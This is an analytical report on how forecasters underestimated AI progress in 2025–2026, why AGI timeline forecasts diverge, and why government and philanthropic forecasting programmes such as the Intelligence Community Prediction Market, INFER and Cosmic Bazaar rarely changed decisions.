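In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Most panellists had expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists came much closer on AI use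 at work, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

The biggest misses were on tests of mathematics and programming. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% a year before that. Both his forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

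Todd's list makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they may turn out to be. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in April, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may still be too high. Many of the panel's other questions, such as how much electricity AI will use in 2027, are about slower changes and haven't resolved. The forecasts on FrontierMath were too low regardless, because AI beat them early and by a wide margin.

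The list also includes forecasts that did well. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of extremely rapid progress, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall progress, however, has been only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

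Predictions that people volunteer, rather than give in surveys, have more often been too high. The blogger jessicata checked a collection of predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. One was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best score was about 37%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. jessicata judged this false, though commenters disagreed about what he had meant. The blogger also points out that people who expect little to happen in the next year seldom announce it.

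A set of forecasts with stated probabilities gives a fairer picture. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten by December. By mid-August it had clearly completed two, finishing a *Pokémon* game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably completed a third, making a simple video game, and arguably a fourth, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal. It was not close to being able to organise a wedding. Planned Obsolescence concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than expected, but four successes by August is close to what the probabilities implied.

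### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one. According to Alexander, top forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving another that year. He gives no source for the figure and doesn't say what would have counted as a solution.

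On 8 September, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of liquids and gases. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up", meaning that some quantities in them become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it the next day.

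One surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But many others also gave low probabilities or late dates. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. His own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The Manifold prediction market *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* stood at 27% in May 2026 for the same deadline. If the chance was the same every month, that implies about 11% for the rest of 2026, which is twice the figure Alexander cites but still low.

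Some earlier forecasters were right to give the same event a low probability. Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 1% chance of solving a problem before July 2025 on clearthis and Caracoa's question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, and it didn't. One person in jessicata's collection had put the chance for 2025 at 60%. Someone who always expected rapid progress would have been wrong about 2025 but right about 2026.

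A forecaster can score well on LEAP's version of the question and still fail to predict what happened. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. A proof published in late 2026 can't be accepted before late 2028, so the question will almost certainly resolve No.

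Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, noticed the rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that this is why he gave 2027 only 2%. If the question resolves No, his Brier score will be 0.0004, compared with 0.81 for someone who foresaw the proofs of 2026 but overlooked the rule and forecast 90%. Mayland also gave 40% for 2030, when the panel's median was about 20%, and his forecast now looks much better than the panel's. The 10% for 2027 is hard to interpret because some panellists were forecasting mathematics and others the institute's procedures.

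### Why forecasters were too low

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. One possible reason is that AI offers few useful base rates. For example, one Millennium problem has been solved in about 25 years, which gives a rate of 4% a year, or 2% for half a year. Several panellists gave low forecasts based on this rate, but it describes human mathematicians and is of very little help in predicting what 10,000 AI agents can do.

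Another possible reason is that superforecasters are generalists who know too little about AI. The 2022 tournament gives this some support, since on the four AI outcomes in the table, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. But ignorance of AI explains only part of the error. The experts' probabilities were also too low, and the AI researchers whose median was 2054 knew the field. On the Millennium question for 2030, LEAP's experts and superforecasters had nearly identical medians.

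Forecasters may also have misjudged trends. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes how predicting no change can beat other forecasts for years, until a large change happens. Someone who learned to forecast this way would be slow to believe in rapid AI progress.

However, extending the right trend would often have worked better than what forecasters did. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace seen since 2024. He often forecast a rate between that pace and the earlier, slower one, but the faster pace continued. He also misread test scores. An improvement that doubles a system's score from 2% to 4% would also take a score of 10% to 20%, but he had expected something more like 12%.

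Forecasts about AI forecasting show the same pattern. According to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster in a LEAP survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. AI matched superforecasters in July, four months before the date Bastani and colleagues had projected in January by extending the trend. Matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, so the panel's forecasts may be less wrong than they look, but extending the trend clearly gave a good forecast.

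Trends can mislead as well, especially where AI has to work in the physical world. Mayland expected driverless cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, a figure he got by doubling the current share every year. The median expert forecast 7.3%. He thought the experts gave too little weight to regulators and to how slowly services expand from city to city. If he is right, the AI experts were too optimistic.

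Bad luck is a weaker explanation. If the four outcomes in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The same improvements in language models raised all the scores, though, so it is fairer to count the outcomes as one large surprise. But the LEAP panel began three years later, when everyone knew about that surprise, and its members' forecasts were again too low.

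Some experts told Alexander that there is no special problem with forecasting AI. The tournament's errors about hydrogen and carbon capture fit this view, since forecasters expected too much of both technologies. AI may simply be the technology that sped up. If so, adding a fixed correction to every AI forecast would be risky. Someone who had learned to expect less from Simon's and Minsky's overoptimistic forecasts would have done even worse in 2022.

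The choice of questions probably exaggerates the forecasters' error. Planned Obsolescence notes that its milestones had to be easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its answers, but they can't easily do the same for planning a wedding. Forecasters can therefore greatly underestimate AI's performance on the tests and still be nearly right about its effects on ordinary work. Such underestimates matter more to a company deciding when to have cyber defences ready than to someone forecasting unemployment, because AI developers can check automatically whether a cyberattack succeeded.

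### AI forecasters on AI

Alexander writes that top AI forecasters, like top human ones, have underestimated AI progress, but he gives no separate scores. Metaculus included AI among the subjects of its spring 2026 bot tournament but reported no separate result for that subject. The near tie between bots and professionals, which Wilson found again in the summer, covers all subjects together. No published test appears to show whether AI forecasters are better or worse than people on questions about AI.

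AI forecasters might well make the same mistakes as human forecasters. They were trained on text about AI by people who mostly expected slower progress, and their training data always ends before the newest models come out. When FutureSearch had language models write questions about AI strategy, the questions tended to be about outdated AI systems. But an AI forecaster can read every new test result within hours and recalculate a trend whenever it changes.

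A direct test of how well AI systems forecast AI progress should be fairly inexpensive, because companies release new models, and researchers publish new scores, almost every month. Hundreds of questions about AI could resolve within a year, but many would depend on the same few models, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. A funder who wants AI forecasting to improve AI policy would probably learn more from this test than from another general forecasting tournament.

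### Why timelines are twenty years apart

Current forecasts of the most important milestones differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports when LEAP panellists expect AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. At the early extreme, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027.

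The heads of AI companies also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, within a few years. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in two to three years. In November, the news site Digg reported a forecast by his co-founder, Shane Legg, for what Legg calls "Minimal AGI".

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
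|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do the work of an AI company's researchers | 2027 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| LEAP experts | The same | Median 2050 |

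The forecasts differ partly because their milestones differ. AI could take over research at an AI company while still being worse than a good diplomat, and a single occupation that AI was slow to master would be enough to delay LEAP's milestone. One person could therefore believe both 2027 for the first row and 2047 for the fourth, but only by also believing that AI able to do AI research would need another twenty years to master the remaining occupations. The AI Futures Project expects such systems to improve themselves and progress to become explosive. Forecasters thus also disagree about how long mastering the remaining occupations would take, and that matters far more to a government than how AGI is defined.

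Small changes in a question's wording can produce very different forecasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance that an AI able to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests would exist by 2060. In a survey soon afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI able to fully replace human labour would exist by 2070. They also gave a 3.8% chance that AI would cause a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070, but only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100 from any cause, which is inconsistent because the second outcome includes the first.

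The record doesn't clearly favour either end of the range. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of experts and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable. Company leaders have a financial interest in making AGI sound close, but Todd found their recent predictions only a little too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months. That is a better record than the superforecasters', but it is based on short-term claims about products and tests, so it is weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do nearly everything.

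Whether rival countries could agree to slow AI development depends partly on politics, so a forecast of when AI capabilities will arrive can't settle it. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Most of the essay's technical forecasts came true, such as chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents, but most of its forecasts about politics and culture did not. Nardo argues that people who foresaw AI's abilities by taking trend lines seriously have no comparable method for politics, where a growing share of the important questions now lie.

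## Case reports and experiments on whether decision-makers use forecasts

From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence analysts could consult a crowd's forecasts, and British officials got a similar service in 2020. The American forecasts may well have been more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, but there is almost no public evidence that either programme changed a decision. People who worked with the American programme mostly blame officials' incentives and lack of interest, which cheaper or more accurate AI forecasts wouldn't automatically fix.

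### Better accuracy and better decisions

Suppose a health ministry can spend $10 million on a stockpile of drugs that would prevent $100 million of harm in an epidemic. The stockpile is worth buying if the chance of an epidemic is above 10%.

If the true chance is 40% and the ministry's forecaster says 20%, the error adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected Brier score. Correcting it would be a big improvement by tournament standards, but the ministry should buy the drugs either way. If the true chance is 12% and the forecaster says 8%, the error adds only 0.0016, which no tournament could detect, but correcting it would reverse the decision and save 0.12 × $100 million − $10 million = $2 million on average.

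Even then, the ministry saves nothing unless it buys the drugs. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* compares ignored forecasters to Cassandra, who foretold the fall of Troy and was not believed, and warns that a more accurate technique won't necessarily produce better policy. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, judges disaster management by the harm it avoids, as when a disaster kills 4,000 people but could have killed 100,000. By that standard, even a perfect hurricane forecast has no value unless someone moves people out of the storm's path.

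### The market that analysts rarely cited

IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the government's classified network in 2010. Staff with security clearances used points instead of money to trade on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. The market price served as the crowd's estimate of the probability. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

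Stastny and Lehner, in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 traditional intelligence reports and put the same questions to the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five analysts who had not worked on them estimated the probabilities the wording implied. The market was significantly more accurate in this comparison, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the evidence didn't yet settle the matter.

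People interpret the same verbal forecast differently. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, asked policy experts what probability they would assign to "moderately likely", and most answers fell between 50% and 75%. If the event happens, a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and one of 75% gets 0.06, where lower is better. Some of the reports' apparent inaccuracy may therefore come from the five readers' guesses about what the words meant, though a minister reading such a report would have to guess too.

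The IARPA tournament that made superforecasters famous ran at the same time, and its winning team beat the classified market by 25–30%, according to Ciocca and colleagues. This compares two crowds, so it doesn't show how much better either was than a finished intelligence report.

Neither the market nor the tournament had much influence on finished reports. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, one of whom estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market, at most about two a year. None of them knew of any attempt to include the tournament's forecasts in a finished report, although analysts did receive its training materials.

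The market also had no agency permanently responsible for it. The National Intelligence Council, which produces analysis for all the intelligence agencies, took it over for a time and then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research mission, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Ciocca and colleagues list 13 forecasting programmes that the US government started between 1994 and 2018, only one of which was still running at the end of 2021. Many were research projects meant to be temporary, so their closure doesn't mean they failed. One closed in 2003, the year it opened, after a controversy about people betting on national security.

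### What the interviewees blamed

Samotin and colleagues asked their interviewees how to turn forecasting experiments into permanent programmes, and sorted the answers by the obstacles they implied. Fifteen of the 25 described bureaucratic politics as an obstacle. Analysts had no professional reason to cite the prediction market, and some may have seen it as a threat because it gave junior and senior analysts' opinions the same weight and because numerical forecasts leave a record of who was wrong.

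Fourteen interviewees said decision-makers lacked interest. One argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%, a problem similar to the ministry's first error above. Another said forecasting tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Twelve thought analysts and officials didn't appreciate how accurate the forecasts were. One former analyst had assumed the market was for bored people without a real job.

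Only two interviewees thought the platforms were too hard to use, and only two complained that the methods were opaque. The small number of complaints about opacity is a little surprising, since people often blame opacity for distrust of algorithms. But when asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, so opacity might have become a bigger obstacle if more people had tried to use the forecasts.

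Most of those who mentioned lack of interest thought a single powerful supporter could overcome it. If an under-secretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would start to provide it. Sixty per cent of the interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality.

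These are the interviewees' opinions about why the market failed, and the researchers found most of the interviewees through forecasting projects. They may think better of forecasting than most officials do, so officials in general could be even less interested in it than the interviews suggest.

### INFER and RAND

In February 2022, a laboratory at the University of Maryland and the company Cultivate Labs launched INFER, a public forecasting site that developed from an earlier one at Georgetown University. It was the first part of a new National Intelligence Council project, and Ciocca and colleagues expected two sites for government staff to follow later that year. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, provided seed money and also paid for the white paper by Ciocca and colleagues, which recommends such platforms. INFER described its users as policymakers in the intelligence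 agencies, the Defense and State Departments and elsewhere.

RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, took over INFER in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025, RAND said it wanted the programme to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (RAND, 2026), a staff announcement from March, still listed the programme. It has since ended, leaving a read-only archive. RAND reports that 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions over seven seasons.

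The accuracy of the forecasts is hard to judge. The archive ranks forecasters against each other, and in 2024 a group of 50 top forecasters consistently beat the wider crowd, but neither fact shows whether the crowd was better than the analysts whom officials would otherwise have consulted. A RAND team was comparing the two on China's efforts to build its own chip-making machines, but doesn't appear to have published the results. Outsiders could still test the crowd against other methods, because the archive preserves its forecasts on 298 scored questions.

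Some people in policy research and government evidently wanted the forecasts. RAND (2024) describes forecasting work for researchers studying Russian propaganda before the German elections, and for an unnamed government "stakeholder" interested in trouble spots from Syria to the South China Sea. But the account is mostly about what the forecasts would do later, such as help inform proposals on AI policy, and it doesn't identify any decision that changed because of them.

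### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform, in April 2020. *The Economist*'s *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. They could use only public information. In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, though only about 200 took part regularly each month.

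The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets standards for British intelligence analysis, was running the programme by February 2023. That month, INFER (2023) announced that the two programmes would compare their forecasts on the same questions about science and technology.

Ciocca and colleagues suggest Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States, mainly because so many people took part. They argue that drawing forecasters from many departments probably improves its accuracy, but they give no accuracy scores. There appears to be no public information about which ministers read the forecasts or what has happened to the programme since 2023. Participation alone is weak evidence of success, since analysts hardly cited the American market even though it attracted 4,300 people.

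### The dispute over funding

In 2026, a dispute broke out over whether philanthropists should keep funding forecasting. A forecaster who held first place on the prediction site Manifold for about a year argued against it in the post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The forecaster estimates that donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Those donors can point to millions of hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria, but the forecaster sees no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision.

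The critic also argues that if forecasts were useful, donors would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but much of their money has gone to platforms and software instead. Kalshi and Polymarket have raised billions of dollars from investors, largely to let people bet on things like basketball and the price of bitcoin. The critic sees forecasting as an enjoyable game that makes people feel productive when they move a market from 57% to 53%.

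Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, shares some of these concerns but thinks forecasting has had more influence than the critic allows. According to Rosenberg, the institute's work has affected AI companies' policies on which safeguards more capable models need. It has also advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the companies or officials would have done the same anyway.

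Outsiders can check some of the other evidence. Policy publications such as the *International AI Safety Report* cite the institute's research, which shows that people read it, but not that they acted on it. The best public example of action is a Coefficient Giving programme to fund harder tests of AI. Rosenberg says it was partly inspired by the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and the funder's announcement cites the tournament. The tournament's forecasters greatly underestimated AI's scores, but even their low forecasts implied that AI would soon be too capable for most existing tests. A badly wrong forecast can therefore still be useful if the direction of its error doesn't affect the decision.

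That example is a single decision, and the funder that made it has also commissioned research from the institute. It is unclear how much the forecasts influenced the decision, because other people were saying that AI needed harder tests.

Forecasts that influence decisions don't always improve them. One reader objected that superforecasters consider AI much less dangerous than many AI safety researchers do, so the superforecasters' advice may have made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That partly answers the objection, but their agreement doesn't prove that the resulting safeguards were right.

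Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Rosenberg's organisation depends on grants, and the people who have seen its confidential case studies are mainly its funders, who would like to believe they spent their money well. The critic's argument is more credible because the critic has made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket and would gain status if people thought forecasting was important. But the critic has also argued against funding forecasting for years and wants the money to go to other causes.

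Rosenberg suggests judging the institute against think tanks and other research organisations, whose influence is similarly hard to trace. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that any of them is good value. Some forecasting projects don't aim to affect decisions directly. The organiser of one such project, an annual survey of AI forecasts, replied to the critic. The survey is meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and who predicts it best. Setting up the 2026 survey took the organiser 18 hours, but the decision to run it was still borderline.

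The founder of Cultivate Labs gave a different explanation for the lack of results. Over twenty years, the founder's two companies had run forecasting projects for more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. Clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the forecasts, but never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on an unwelcome forecast, such as a late product launch, would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder sells forecasting software and so has an incentive to blame the customers, but many of the intelligence officials gave similar reasons.

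The closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 is only weak evidence for the critic's view. The funder still makes some forecasting grants, and its grantmakers often predict how their grants will turn out and later check whether they were right. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, writes that prediction markets "struggle to be connected to real world decisions". Sempere has long supported forecasting, but the funder had just declined to renew Sempere's own grant.

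### Experiments with advice

Unlike case reports, experiments can show what people would have done without a forecast, but most have measured something other than real decisions.

In a 2024 trial by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. One group had a version of GPT-4 with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had an older model that gave no numerical forecasts. People with either version of GPT-4 were 24–28% more accurate than the control group.

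Oddly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. Perhaps both supplied useful facts, or made people think for longer. One unusual question also had a large effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Six questions are too few to establish how much good advice helps, and today's models would give much better advice. Some users might now do best by copying the AI's forecast.

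The participants had no decisions to make, so the trial shows only that AI can improve people's forecasts. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers who interviewed the intelligence officials, came closer to testing decisions in a 2017 study with Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser. They gave national security professionals hypothetical choices with the probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. This suggests that numerical forecasts can influence officials' hypothetical choices, but not that the choices were better.

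Experiments on whether people trust algorithms have had mixed results. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human. But in experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

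People may trust an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, which would reconcile these results. That would be a problem for AI forecasting, whose main attraction is that its mistakes can be seen. Even a perfectly calibrated system will often look wrong, and an official who remembers two or three apparent mistakes may stop consulting it. However, these experiments predate modern chatbots, and people who use AI every day may be more forgiving.

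Researchers could settle much of this with a randomised trial, giving AI forecasts to some managers or officials making real decisions and comparing their outcomes with those of others who got none. During the funding dispute, a researcher who works on a forecasting platform for social scientists knew of no randomised trial of forecasts' effects on organisations, but was working on one.

### What AI might change

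Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster to produce. Policy researchers could ask exactly the question they care about, upload confidential documents and get a detailed explanation. Each of these changes would help with some of the obstacles that made earlier programmes fail.

Price probably matters least in whether decision-makers use forecasts. At the $8 that Scott Alexander paid for an AI forecast, one forecast for each of RAND's 409 questions would have cost about $3,300. Intelligence analysts rarely cited forecasts even when they were free on their own network.

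Choosing the question may matter more, since several interviewees complained that the market's forecasts weren't relevant to their work. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, told the Harvard Kennedy School panel that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about. A crowd can handle only a few dozen questions at a time, but an AI system could answer one that an official thought of an hour before a meeting. The answer would still need to be relevant to the decision, which AI forecasters can't yet guarantee.

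Security rules make it hard to use confidential documents in forecasting. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that an in-house prediction market works best when analysts from different desks can trade on the same question, but that these rules deliberately keep their information separate. The same rules would prevent one AI system from reading everyone's files. Each office could have its own copy of the system, but then no copy would have all the information.

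AI might also improve or worsen the bureaucratic politics. An AI forecaster doesn't expose which analysts were wrong, so they have less reason to fear it than a market that records their accuracy. But it could threaten their status more, since it might replace their judgment altogether. Tetlock told the Harvard panel that prominent experts have little to gain from giving numerical forecasts, because at best they tie with other people and at worst they lose status. Those experts may not welcome an AI that makes such forecasts in their place.

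In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues that AI forecasts will spread more easily than human ones. He guesses that human forecasting methods are useful, but not so useful that an outsider who adopts them can easily outcompete experienced professionals, so the professionals are slow to change their habits. AI developers, by contrast, are already used to measuring performance with numbers. Organisations will also have stronger reasons to switch as AI gains more advantages over human experts.

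This argument is more convincing for companies than for governments. A hedge fund that ignores good forecasts will lose money to one that doesn't, but a foreign ministry rarely faces a rival ministry that could take over its work. Finnveden also expects friction with governments, and tentatively suggests developing the tools elsewhere first. He would like AI companies to have their own forecasting teams, because the companies' leaders will make some of the most important decisions.

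Finnveden suggests that people may be more willing to invest in a new method before they know its results, because they expect it to support what they already believe. A health ministry could therefore agree in March to buy the drugs if, in June, a chosen forecaster puts the chance of an epidemic above 10%. If the forecast turned out to be unwelcome, breaking that agreement would be more embarrassing than ignoring a forecast nobody had asked for. The founder of Cultivate Labs also wants more research on such commitments, which could be a better use of charitable money than another small gain in accuracy.

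Such a rule shouldn't run automatically. Kayyem wants predictive tools to bring officials to the point of decision, but a human to remain responsible for what happens next. The official could override the rule if, for example, the forecaster had misread the question, but would have to explain why.

Some of the benefits of forecasting come from doing it yourself. Harford compares getting a forecast from AI to having a chatbot write your essay, because in both cases you miss out on the thinking. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. If Cosmic Bazaar has taught British officials to question their certainty, that could be worth more than its forecasts, and officials would lose that benefit if AI did the forecasting for them.

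### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts become harder to score once people act on them. Suppose a port has an 80% chance of suffering a cyberattack this year, and the government can cut that to 10% by replacing the port's software. The government will replace it only if a forecaster it trusts puts the chance of an attack at 50% or more.

If the forecaster says 80%, the government replaces the software and the true chance becomes 10%. If the forecaster says 10%, the government does nothing and the true chance stays at 80%, so no forecast can be right. The helpful warning of 80% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A developer who trained an AI forecaster on such cases would teach it not to give useful warnings.

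Tournaments mostly avoid this problem because few people act on their forecasts. As AI forecasters gain influence, their scores will become a worse measure of their skill. The opposite problem occurs when a warning scores well because it caused the harm it predicted, such as a bank run.

Someone might use forecasts to influence events on purpose. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he is not reassured that some of the world's most powerful companies control the AI systems that will make them. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says the only way to be certain where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A company whose forecasts moved markets or elections could profit from skewing a few of them, and its overall accuracy might hardly change.

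For the port, the forecaster could avoid the contradiction by giving two probabilities, 80% if the government leaves the software alone and 10% if it replaces it. The government would then have the information it needs, and both forecasts could be right. But if the government replaced the software, it would never find out whether the 80% was right.
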